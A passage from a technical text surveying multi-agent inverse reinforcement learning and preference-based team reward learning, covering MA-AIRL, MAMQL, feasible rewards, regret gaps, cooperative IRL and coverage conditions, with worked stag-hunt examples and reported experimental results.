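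The method, MA-AIRL, uses a variant called the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, which is defined by a procedure. In a one-step game, start from any joint action and let the agents take turns. On its turn, agent $i$ keeps the others' current actions $a_{-i}$ fixed and redraws its own with probability

$$P(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda R_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\big(\lambda R_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big)}.$$

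The parameter $\lambda$ sets how rational the agents are. They choose at random when it is near zero and always pick the best reply when it is very large. The equilibrium is the set of frequencies that the joint actions settle to after many rounds. For tasks with several steps, the procedure starts at the last step and works backwards, using expected future return instead of immediate reward.

If all agents share one reward, the probability of a joint action is proportional to $\exp(\lambda R(\mathbf{a}))$. For example, in the stag hunt, a standard game, two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. Suppose they share a reward of 3 if both hunt the stag, 1 if both hunt hares and 0 otherwise, with $\lambda = 1$.

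| Joint action | Shared reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 81% |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | 11% |
| First hunts stag, second hare | 0 | 4% |
| First hunts hare, second stag | 0 | 4% |

Each hunter goes after the stag 85 per cent of the time. If they chose independently, they would disagree in about a quarter of hunts, but in the table they disagree in 8 per cent. The equilibrium therefore requires the demonstrators' choices to be correlated, and the choices of team members who act separately may not be.

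### The pseudolikelihood objective

Given this model, the natural choice of reward is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. In the stag hunt, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' frequencies equals the difference between their rewards, so $\ln(0.81/0.04)$ recovers the difference of 3. This estimate depends on the hunters' mistakes. If every reward were ten times as large, a disagreement would have a probability of about $10^{-13}$, and no recording would contain one. Very competent demonstrators therefore leave little evidence of how bad the alternatives are.

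In longer tasks there is no closed formula for the joint policy. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise a pseudolikelihood, which multiplies together each agent's probability of acting as it did, given what the others actually did:

$$\sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \; \sum_t \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_i\big(a_i^t \mid a_{-i}^t, s^t\big).$$

Each term compares an agent's action only with that agent's own alternatives. Yu and colleagues prove that a solution of the resulting equations approaches the reward that maximizes the full likelihood as the number of demonstrations grows. They assume that the demonstrations are independent samples from the equilibrium.

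With limited data the replacement has a cost that the theorem does not show. Suppose both hunters go after the stag in every recorded hunt. Writing S for stag and H for hare, each recording contributes

$$\log \frac{e^{R(S,S)}}{e^{R(S,S)} + e^{R(H,S)}} + \log \frac{e^{R(S,S)}}{e^{R(S,S)} + e^{R(S,H)}}.$$

The reward for both hunting hares, $R(H,H)$, does not appear in the pseudolikelihood, so these data cannot lower its estimate. The pseudolikelihood compares each recorded joint action only with those that differ from it in one agent's choice. The full likelihood would include $R(H,H)$ because its denominator sums over all four joint actions, so the absence of joint hare hunts would lower the estimate.

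### Reading the reward from a discriminator

The pseudolikelihood still contains sums over all possible trajectories, which are too large to compute. MA-AIRL estimates them by training the reward against a team of learners. Each agent $i$ has a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a given state and joint action came from the demonstrators and not from the learners. It has a fixed form,

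$$D_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{\exp f_i(s, \mathbf{a})}{\exp f_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + q_i(a_i \mid s)},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that the learner's current policy gives to its action, and $f_i$ is the only part that the network learns. Training alternates between two updates. The discriminators learn to tell demonstrations from the learners' latest attempts, and the learners then adjust their policies to raise

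$$\log D_i - \log(1 - D_i) = f_i(s, \mathbf{a}) - \log q_i(a_i \mid s).$$

So the learner is maximising $f_i$ plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and $f_i$ serves as its reward.

The discriminator's fixed form matters at the end of training. Once the learners behave exactly like the demonstrators, the best any discriminator can do is output one half everywhere. In MA-GAIL, an earlier method with an ordinary discriminator, this means no reward can be recovered from it. In MA-AIRL, an output of one half requires $\exp f_i$ to equal $q_i$, so $f_i$ still records which actions the demonstrators preferred.

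At that point $f_i$ is close to an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state, including its later consequences. To separate the immediate reward from those consequences, Yu and colleagues write

$$f_i = g_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s),$$

with two networks $g_i$ and $h_i$. Along a trajectory, each discounted $h_i(s')$ cancels against the $-h_i(s)$ of the next step, so the $h_i$ terms do not affect which policy is best. The function $g_i$ is the learned reward. In single-agent tasks, this separation recovers the true reward up to a constant under suitable assumptions.

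MA-AIRL learns a separate reward for each agent, without any information about whether the agents cooperate. These rewards amount to a shared reward only if they agree. Yu and colleagues report that the agents' learned rewards were highly correlated with each other in the cooperative tasks.

### The cooperative experiments of 2019

Those tasks took place in particle worlds, simple two-dimensional simulations in which the agents are moving dots. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to reach three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker has to guide a listener to the right landmark. Yu and colleagues trained expert agents on the true reward and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps each. Both MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL started from policies already trained to copy the recordings.

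| Team | True return, navigation | True return, communication |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| MA-AIRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random policy | −391.3 | −125.8 |

In the navigation task, MA-AIRL closed almost 99 per cent of the gap between random and expert performance, and MA-GAIL closed about 97 per cent. In the communication task, the two methods differed by less than 0.1, while results varied by about 1.6 between training runs, so neither method is clearly better.

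Yu and colleagues also compared the learned and true returns of trajectories, using Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line relates the two, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings. For MA-GAIL, the Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.56 and 0.79 in the navigation task, and 0.61 and 0.88 in the communication task. Yu and colleagues report much higher values for MA-AIRL in both tasks. In a competitive task, where one agent tries to keep another from a target, the average Pearson correlation was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. During navigation training, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and then fell steeply, while MA-AIRL's stayed high.

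MA-GAIL's results also show that good imitation does not require a good reward. Its team scored within 3 per cent of the experts on the random-to-expert scale, even as the reward signal became less informative.

### Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning

Later work dropped the discriminator. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, introduced Multi-Agent Marginal Q-Learning (MAMQL). For each agent it estimates the expected return of that agent's own action, averaged over what its teammates are likely to do:

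$$\bar Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big].$$

In MAMQL, each agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \bar Q_i)$, so the estimate $\bar Q_i$ determines its policy. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $\bar Q_i$ gives an implied reward for the current step. Training raises this implied reward on the demonstrators' moves, though each further increase counts for less, and lowers the value of the learners' own behaviour. MAMQL then fits a reward on joint actions whose average over the teammates' actions equals the implied reward.

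Haynam and colleagues tested it in three simulated domains. In Gems, two agents on a grid each receive a reward of 1 for every gem of their own colour. Purple gems give six times as much, but only if both agents stand on purple gems at the same moment. In Overcooked, the only domain with a fully shared reward, two cooks prepare onion soup, and each receives 10 whenever either delivers one. In the third domain, four cars cross an intersection, and each receives 2 for arriving and −4 for a collision.

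| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, multi-agent version | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL builds on IQ-Learn, a single-agent method. It needed 13,000, 4,000 and 10,000 episodes to converge in the three domains, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for the multi-agent version of IQ-Learn and 100,000 for MA-AIRL. The squared error between learned and true rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller for MAMQL than for the baselines. MA-AIRL performed near expert level in the particle worlds but not in these tasks, at least in the version that Haynam and colleagues ran.

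The weakest result is in the one fully shared task. Haynam and colleagues define the return as the sum over both agents, so each soup adds 20. Over three episodes, the MAMQL team delivers about two soups, while the experts deliver more than three. The demonstrators were also trained agents rather than people, and Haynam and colleagues caution that their model of rational choice may miss human biases.

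Averaging over teammates also hides how an agent's reward depends on what its teammates do. In a stag hunt where the true reward for hunting the stag is 3 with a partner's help and 0 without it, a hunter whose partner helps nine times in ten gets 2.7 on average. A reward of 2.7 regardless of what the partner does fits that average just as well, but agents trained on it would have no reason to wait for each other.

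### What a high correlation shows

A correlation describes only the trajectories on which someone measured it, so the learned reward may be wrong on others, as it was for the robots at the door. Suppose a learned reward for the stag hunt is correct except that it gives 100 when both hunters go after hares. Its correlation with the true reward is still 1 on any set of hunts in which at least one hunter goes after the stag.

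During training, MA-AIRL has some protection against such errors because the reward keeps changing as the learners exploit its weaknesses. If they discover that hunting hares together earns a high reward, their next attempts contain many hare hunts, the discriminators learn to distinguish these from the demonstrations, and $f_i$ falls. This protection ends when the designers freeze the reward and use it to train another team, perhaps in a new environment. The frozen reward may be wrong about behaviour that the original learners abandoned long ago, or never tried because they started out as copies of the demonstrators.

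Haynam and colleagues measured reward error along the learners' training trajectories. These trajectories include early, clumsy behaviour that goes beyond the demonstrations, but they omit whatever the learners did not try. The method calls for an average over all the teammates' possible actions, but training instead uses the next state that the demonstrators actually reached. This is a good approximation only once the learners act much like the demonstrators.

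A direct test would freeze the learned reward, train a new team on it from random starting policies, and measure the team's true return. Neither Haynam and colleagues nor the main text of Yu and colleagues reports such a test. The returns in both tables come from policies that learned alongside the reward, so they are evidence of good imitation. It is still unknown whether a new team that optimised these rewards hard would also achieve a high true return.

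### Rewards consistent with an observed equilibrium

More demonstrations of the same behaviour would not necessarily help. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the whole set of rewards under which the observed behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, and call these rewards feasible. If $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from state $s$ under the observed joint policy $\pi$, feasibility requires

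$$V_i^{(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})}(s)$$

for every agent, every state and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$. When two hunters always go after the stag, this comes down to two conditions: neither may gain by switching to hares alone. The reward for both hunting hares is unconstrained, just as in the pseudolikelihood.

Freihaut and Ramponi show how far feasible rewards can depart from the original stag hunt. Some remove the equilibrium in which both hunt hares, and others add equilibria in which one hunts the stag and the other a hare. The consequences can be worse for a team with a shared reward. A reward of 3 when both hunt the stag, 100 when both hunt hares and 0 otherwise is feasible, because a hunter who switches from the stag alone loses 3. The team gets the 100 only if both switch, and an algorithm that searches over joint policies can find that change.

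Assuming that the demonstrators found the best joint action would exclude this reward, because no other joint action could then have a higher reward. Assuming only that they reached an equilibrium leaves many spurious rewards that the designer cannot rule out. The stronger assumption is risky, however, because people often settle into a convention that works tolerably well and that nobody can improve alone. A designer who assumes this convention is optimal may mistake it for the goal.

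Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring a feasible reward to support every equilibrium of the original game, but in general even one equilibrium is intractable to compute. They then turn to demonstrators who choose with some randomness, as in the quantal response equilibrium. In their example, the hunters have rationality parameters of 0.5 and 1 and go after the stag 78 and 89 per cent of the time. Let $A$ be a hunter's reward when both hunt the stag, $B$ for hunting a hare while the other hunts the stag, $C$ for the reverse, and $D$ for two hares. The observed frequencies then give approximately

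$$0.89(A-B) - 0.11(D-C) = 2.58, \qquad 0.78(A-B) - 0.22(D-C) = 2.14,$$

so $A - B$ is about 3 and $D - C$ about 1. This rules out a reward of 100 for two hares, unless hunting the stag alone pays 99. It takes two equations to get there, and they differ only because one hunter is less rational than the other. The calculation also uses the symmetry of the game and assumes that the observer knows both rationality parameters.

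Randomness in the team's behaviour is not generally enough to determine the reward of each joint action. Freihaut and Ramponi show that an agent's behaviour reveals only the average reward of each of its actions, weighted by how often the other agents take theirs. The same limit applies to MAMQL. If a team has five agents that act independently, with six actions each, 25 probabilities fully describe its behaviour in a state, but the shared reward has 7,776 values in that state, one for each joint action. Observing the team for longer gives more precise estimates of the 25 probabilities but does not provide any more of them.

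Restricting the form of the reward can make it recoverable from demonstrations. For two-player zero-sum games, Freihaut and Ramponi show that a reward made up of one term per player can be recovered up to a constant. The same additive form led the two robots at the door to carry at the same time.

They also derive how many samples are enough to estimate the feasible set when an algorithm can query every state and joint action. This number is proportional to the number of joint actions, so it grows exponentially with team size. For demonstrators who choose their actions with some randomness, it also grows with the inverse fourth power of the rarest action's probability, so halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16.

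Demonstrators who have only just met may not be in equilibrium. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) models team members who do not know each other's goals and infer them during the task. The algorithm starts from a list of possible goal profiles, such as searching for victims or treating them, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate what each member would have believed about the other at each moment. It then infers each member's reward separately, given those beliefs. In a simulated two-player rescue mission, it recovered rewards close to the true ones when the list contained profiles close to the teammates' real goals. When the list included profiles with the opposite goals, the inference did not converge. The method does not assume equilibrium, but it does assume that the designers can list roughly what the demonstrators might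 believe about each other.

### Matching value and matching regret

Designers could give up on finding the reward and ask only that the new team behave like the demonstrators. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, examine what this guarantees. They imagine a coordinator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each agent. Let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrated joint policy, $\pi$ the learned one, and $J_i$ agent $i$'s expected return. The value gap,

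$$\max_i \big[J_i(\pi_E) - J_i(\pi)\big],$$

measures how much worse off an agent can be if everyone follows the recommendations. Regret measures how much an agent could gain by ignoring them:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big[J_i(\phi_i \circ \pi) - J_i(\pi)\big],$$

where the deviation $\phi_i$ replaces some of agent $i$'s recommended actions with others while all the other agents comply. The regret gap is $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) - \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_E)$.

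For a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal. For several agents, Tang and colleagues prove that a policy matching the demonstrators' regret under every possible reward and deviation also matches their value, but that a policy can match their value without matching their regret. Their counterexample is a game of $H$ steps in which two agents share one reward. The demonstrators both start with action 1 and follow a path on which every reward is 0. If agent 1 chose action 2 instead, the team would reach a state that the demonstrators never visit. The demonstrators would both choose action 3 there, and agent 1 could not reach any reward by changing only its own action. The learned policy copies the demonstrators perfectly on their path but has both agents choose action 1 in the unvisited state. If agent 1 chooses action 2 there while its partner chooses action 1, the team moves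 onto a second path, where the reward is 1 at each of $H - 2$ steps.

The learned policy and the demonstrators visit the same states and take the same actions equally often, so the value gap is zero under any reward. The regret gap, however, is $H - 2$, or 48 in a game of 50 steps. Even unlimited recordings would not reveal the difference, because it depends on what the demonstrators would have done at a junction they never reach.

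In this example the deviation benefits everyone. When agents share a true reward, nobody can gain by making the team worse off, and regret is the largest improvement one member could make alone. The demonstrators have zero regret because they are in an equilibrium with a return of 0 that no single agent can improve. The copy has high regret because it happens to let one agent raise the team's return by changing its own behavior. A large regret gap is a warning when drivers have different destinations, but in a cooperative team it may only mean that one member could improve the return for everyone.

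Regret also says nothing about accidents. It takes the best deviation for the deviating agent, and one option is always to comply, so a slip that ruins the team's work does not add to it. To judge how a team copes when one robot breaks down, designers need a different comparison, which appears as the first bracket when Tang and colleagues split up the gain from a deviation:

$$J_i(\phi_i \circ \pi) - J_i(\pi) = \big[J_i(\phi_i \circ \pi) - J_i(\phi_i \circ \pi_E)\big] + \big[J_i(\phi_i \circ \pi_E) - J_i(\pi_E)\big] + \big[J_i(\pi_E) - J_i(\pi)\big].$$

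The first bracket compares the two teams after the same deviation. The second involves only the demonstrators, and the third is the difference in value between the teams when no one deviates. Imitating the demonstrators in the states they usually visit controls only the third.

One can also compute the demonstrators' regret under the learned reward instead of the true one. If this regret is positive, a single agent can increase the learned reward by deviating from the demonstrated behaviour, so training will tend to push that agent away from it. When the demonstrators act independently, Freihaut and Ramponi's feasible rewards are essentially those that make this regret zero. But even then, two agents may gain by deviating together, such as by switching to hares for a reward of 100.

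### Two algorithms for the regret gap

Controlling the regret gap requires information about what the demonstrators would do after a deviation. Tang and colleagues give two algorithms for obtaining it. Both assume recoverability, which means that after any single deviation, one further wrong step changes the demonstrators' expected return by at most a constant $u$. This excludes tasks in which one agent's move can cause a crash that even the demonstrators could not recover from.

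MALICE works from recordings alone and assumes that the demonstrators visit every state with a probability of at least $\beta$. It gives more weight to imitation errors in states that become likely after a deviation. If $d(s)$ is how often a team visits state $s$, an error there counts in proportion to

$$\frac{d^{\,\phi_i \circ \pi}(s)}{d^{\,\pi_E}(s)},$$

and the algorithm minimises the error under the worst deviation by any agent. A state that the demonstrators visit once in a thousand steps, but that one agent's deviation would make ten times as common, counts tenfold. With a weighted error of $\varepsilon$, the regret gap is at most of order $\varepsilon u H$. Ordinary imitation and inverse reinforcement learning have a bound of order $\varepsilon u H/\beta$ under the same assumptions, which is a thousand times larger for $\beta = 0.001$, and Tang and colleagues show that this worst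 case can occur. Theorems about preference data rest on a related condition called unilateral coverage.

BLADES does not require coverage, but it needs experts who can answer questions. It simulates each deviation, records the states that the team reaches, and queries the experts for what they would recommend there. Its bound is also of order $\varepsilon u H$.

Both algorithms go through every possible deviation of every agent, unless the designers choose a smaller set. With ten states and six actions, a single agent has $6^{60}$ possible deviations, more than $10^{46}$. Tang and colleagues describe the algorithms as idealised and leave practical versions to future work, so no experiment shows how well they perform.

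### Demonstrators who know that they are teaching

BLADES has to ask the experts about situations that their work never produces. People who know that a machine is learning from them could show it such situations unprompted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot who share one reward. Only the person knows the reward's parameters $\theta$, so the person has an incentive to teach and the robot to learn. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best reply to a person who works as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can generally do better if the person works differently.

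In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, but only the person knows $\theta$. The person first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the person just makes the more valuable item, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that $\theta$ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the two have agreed that one of each means "I value them about equally", the person makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's items are worth 0.04 less than before, but the combined total is more than 3 higher.

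Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations in a navigation task on a grid with two areas of high reward. The robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in both cases. The expert demonstration took the most rewarding route, and the robot learned little from it beyond where the highest reward was. The teaching demonstration, which an algorithm chose for its effect on the robot's estimate of the reward, passed through both areas and led to a more accurate estimate.

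The model has one teacher and one learner, but its lesson also matters for teams, because demonstrations often leave out joint actions that competent people avoid. Demonstrators at the spring-loaded door could both carry once, on purpose, to show what happens. But they would have to mark the attempt as a failure, because an algorithm that treats every demonstration as good work would learn to imitate it.

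A learner can also infer the wrong reward if it assumes that people are teaching when they are merely working. Suppose a warehouse has two equally valuable shelves, and a worker fetches what is needed from the nearer one and leaves. A learner that assumes ordinary work can explain this by the shorter walk and remains unsure about the farther shelf. A learner that assumes teaching expects a teacher to show both valuable shelves, so it gives the farther one a low reward. It may also interpret a worker's detour to greet a colleague as a sign that the place is valuable, and a team trained on that reward would gather there. The opposite mismatch can be harmless. In the navigation task, the robot assumed ordinary work and still learned more from the teaching route, because the algorithm had designed the route for a robot with that assumption.

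## Learning a team's reward from preferences in Overcooked and particle worlds

Comparisons can provide information that demonstrations leave out, because people can judge bad attempts as well as good ones. At the spring-loaded door, one scored attempt in which both robots carried was enough to correct the reward, once the reward's form allowed for an interaction. It is hard to know which bad attempts the data must include. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical answer and tests it in Overcooked, a two-agent cooking game, and in three particle worlds.

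The algorithm learns offline from a fixed set of compared recordings and cannot collect more. Each agent has its own reward and its own preference between the two recordings in each pair. A team with a shared reward is the special case in which all the rewards are the same.

### Three kinds of coverage

The theory describes each state and joint action by a list of numbers, the feature vector $\psi(s, \mathbf{a})$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Learning the reward then means estimating the weights. A comparison is informative only about features on which the two recordings differ, so the evidence in a dataset $D$ adds up in the matrix

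$$\Sigma_D = \lambda I + \sum_{(\tau, \tau') \in D} \big(\psi(\tau) - \psi(\tau')\big)\big(\psi(\tau) - \psi(\tau')\big)^{\top},$$

where $\psi(\tau)$ lists the features of every step in a recording and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The uncertainty about the reward of a joint action is $\sqrt{\psi^\top \Sigma_D^{-1} \psi}$. It is small when many comparisons vary the features of that joint action. Adding it up along the path of a joint policy $\pi$, together with a similar term for the state transitions, gives the policy's total uncertainty $U_D(\pi)$.

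Zhang and colleagues use this quantity to define three kinds of coverage of a Nash equilibrium $\pi^*$. The last column of the table shows how many joint actions the data must cover in a one-step task where five agents have six actions each and every joint action has its own feature.

| Coverage | Quantity that must be small | Joint actions to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | $U_D(\pi^*)$ | 1 |
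| Unilateral | $\max_{i, \pi_i} U_D(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ | 26 |
| Uniform | $\max_{\pi} U_D(\pi)$ | 7,776 |

A dataset has unilateral coverage if it includes the equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it, in which one agent alone changes its behaviour. At the door, "A carries, B holds" is an equilibrium, and if B alone changes its action, both robots carry. The designers' original record didn't include that case, so it had single-policy coverage but not unilateral coverage.

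### Why the equilibrium alone is not enough

The proof that single-policy coverage is insufficient uses two small games in which the row player tries to maximize the score and the column player tries to minimize it.

| Row's action | Column's action | In the data | Score in game 1 | Score in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

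Whatever the other player does, each player's best action is action 1 in game 1 and action 2 in game 2. The data contain the equilibrium of each game but look the same for both, so no algorithm can determine which game produced them. The Nash gap of a joint policy is the sum of what each player could gain by changing only its own behaviour. For any joint policy, the gaps in the two games add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

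This proof concerns opponents, so its result does not apply directly to a team with a shared reward. A centrally controlled team counts as a single agent, and for single agents Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that it is enough for the data to cover the best policy. The algorithm must then be pessimistic, meaning that it penalises behaviour the data do not cover. In the door example, designers who considered only the pairs of actions in their record would choose a pair worth 10, however high the learned reward for both carrying. A team can still fail if the data cover only an inferior equilibrium, or if the penalty applies to each agent's action separately.

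### Why one-agent deviations are enough

Whether a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium depends only on its own return and on the returns after unilateral deviations. The algorithm in the second theorem relies on this. For every candidate policy, it computes the lowest return consistent with the data and the highest return that each agent might reach by deviating. It adds the differences over the agents to get a cautious estimate of the Nash gap, then outputs the policy with the smallest estimate. If the data cover an equilibrium and all unilateral deviations from it, the estimate for that equilibrium is close to zero. The output policy's estimate cannot be larger than that, and with high probability its true gap is no larger than its estimate.

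In the stag hunt, unilateral coverage requires comparisons that include both hunters going after the stag and either one switching to hares alone. A reward of 100 for two hares fits such data. The algorithm still avoids choosing two hares, because a very low reward for them also fits, which makes the cautious estimate of the gap large. Ordinary training on a single fitted reward lacks this protection, so the guarantee depends on the algorithm as much as on the data. Zhang and colleagues note that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and their experiments use a different one.

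The covered equilibrium may also be inferior. In the tabletop example, comparisons of both robots sorting screws with one robot lifting alone meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem would allow the team to keep sorting screws.

### When the reward is not linear

Assuming a linear reward lets evidence about one joint action count as evidence about another. This makes learning feasible in large games, but the uncertainty measure becomes misleading if the true reward is not linear in the chosen features. Suppose the designers at the door make 1,000 comparisons of each mixed pair against both holding, with $\lambda = 1$. If the only features are whether A carries and whether B carries, the uncertainty about both carrying falls to $\sqrt{2/1001}$, about 0.04. The reward of 20 would then count as well supported under the theory, although the true reward is −10. If each joint action has its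 own feature, every reward is linear and the uncertainty about both carrying stays at 1 however many of these comparisons the designers add. But then evidence about one joint action says nothing about the others, and the number of weights grows as fast as the number of joint actions.

False preferences make it harder to drop the assumption of a linear reward. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study datasets in which an attacker has arbitrarily altered a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the samples. They keep the linear form partly because they know of no method that reliably fits more general rewards to corrupted preferences. For a game with $n$ agents, their bound on the Nash gap contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data of the same quality. This term grows almost in proportion to $n\varepsilon$ under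 uniform coverage and to $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under unilateral coverage. With 1 per cent of the samples corrupted, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1, ten times as large as $\varepsilon$, and removing three quarters of the false samples only halves $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

Both of these algorithms are computationally intractable. A third is much faster but finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents may follow a common signal, as when the robots at the door take turns, and no agent gains by deciding to ignore the signal before seeing it.

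### From simulated preferences to a trained team

Zhang and colleagues trained expert agents on the true reward and kept earlier versions of them as rookies. They recorded 38,400 episodes of 26 steps in each particle world and 960 episodes of 400 steps in Overcooked, then formed ten times as many pairs as episodes. They used the Bradley-Terry model to generate preferences from the true returns instead of collecting them from people. With the steepness they chose, an episode that was better by one standard deviation was preferred about 99 per cent of the time.

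A neural network then learned a reward for each step. Comparisons of whole episodes leave open when the team earned its reward, since 10 at the last step explains a preference as well as 1 at each of ten steps. The plain fit often produced a few sharp spikes, which are hard to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a smoothing term that penalises squared differences between the rewards of neighbouring steps. A separate imitation model estimated $\pi_b(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$, the probability of each joint action in the dataset. Finally, the team trained with value decomposition to maximise

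$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h r_{\text{std}}(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h) + \beta \log \pi_b(\mathbf{a}_h \mid s_h)\Big],$$

where $r_{\text{std}}$ is the learned reward in units of its standard deviation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

The reward used in practice is less general than the one in the theory. It is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action, much like the additive reward in the door example. Because the state is an input, the network can give a different reward when a teammate is already standing at the stove. But the reward for one agent's action cannot depend on what a teammate does in the same step.

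### Returns by dataset

Zhang and colleagues kept the total number of recordings the same and mixed recordings of four kinds of team: experts, experts with one rookie, rookies only, and agents that act at random. In Spread, agents have to cover landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other one knows.

| Dataset | Experts : one rookie : rookies : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
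|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

In Overcooked, the team trained on expert recordings alone earned a true return of almost zero. Adding random play helped only some runs, and returns varied by 55 points around a mean of 35.26. Replacing some expert recordings with recordings of experts and one rookie raised the true return to 221.80. This fits the theory, although a few rookies cover only a small part of the possible deviations.

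Two random cooks probably never get far enough to serve a dish, so their recordings contain no mistakes made late in the recipe, even though random play in principle covers every joint action, including all unilateral deviations. An expert paired with a rookie can reach those later steps. Comparisons between expert and random play are also so easy that almost any difference between the two predicts the preference label.

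In Spread, the choice of dataset made no measurable difference. In Tag, where a team of predators hunts a prey with a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues report that the share of expert data mattered more than diversity, because catching the prey takes precise movement. The benefit of varied data therefore depends on the task, and the evidence that including one-agent deviations helps comes mainly from Overcooked. Team size also affected the results in Spread. With four agents, the team trained on the Mix-Unilateral data earned −31.13 per agent, compared with −50.83 for random play, but with seven agents it earned −25.48, worse than the −23.62 for random play.

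### Recognising experts by their opening moves

Expert teams often begin every episode the same way, for example with a fixed sequence of moves or signals. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward model can use this pattern as a shortcut. If only experts open this way, and experts win every comparison, a model can fit the preferences perfectly by rewarding the opening, regardless of how the episode ends. A team trained on such a reward could perform the opening and then do nothing useful.

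Recordings of teams with one rookie can stop the experts' opening moves from predicting which episode is preferred. The experts may open as usual, but the episode ends badly, so the reward model has to fit the preference using something other than their opening. Smoothing might also help by penalizing a reward concentrated entirely on the first few steps.

The experimental evidence for the shortcut is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothing sometimes lowered the error on the preference data, and they attributed this to less reliance on shortcuts. In Tag, a very small amount of smoothing reduced the error from 0.465 to 0.431. But at the strength used in the main particle-world experiments, the error was slightly higher than without smoothing in all three worlds. Turning smoothing off lowered the true return in Spread and Reference, but not in Tag or Overcooked. The paper has no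 experiment in which a team carries out the expert opening, collects the learned reward and fails at the task.

### What the penalty contributes

The table gives true returns for teams trained on the Diversified dataset. The penalty had a far larger effect than smoothing in Tag and Overcooked, while smoothing mattered more in Reference. In Spread, removing either one lowered the return by a similar amount.

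| $\beta$ | Spread | Tag | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22.56 | 4.11 | −19.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −22.03 | 4.25 | −19.37 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −20.82 | 10.96 | −18.89 | 149.53 |
| 10 | −20.46 | 28.88 | −18.33 | 238.89 |
| 100 | −20.35 | 29.53 | −18.54 | 240.00 |

In Reference, the learned reward works nearly as well without the penalty, so it must contain much of what the team needs to know. In Overcooked, the team scores nothing when trained without the penalty, and all ten runs score exactly 240 when the penalty is at its highest setting. The Overcooked team may therefore be mostly imitating the recorded experts, with the learned reward adding little.

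The fit between the learned and true rewards supports this suspicion but does not settle it. Zhang and colleagues standardised both rewards at each step and measured their average squared difference, which is 2 for two unrelated signals. In Overcooked it ranged from 1.72 to 2.17, and the Pure-Expert data gave the best value but produced the worst team. Zhang and colleagues argue that the measure is unsuitable here because rewarding a team for cooking a dish instead of serving it gives nearly the same return per episode but a squared difference of 2. Comparing whole-episode returns would avoid this problem.

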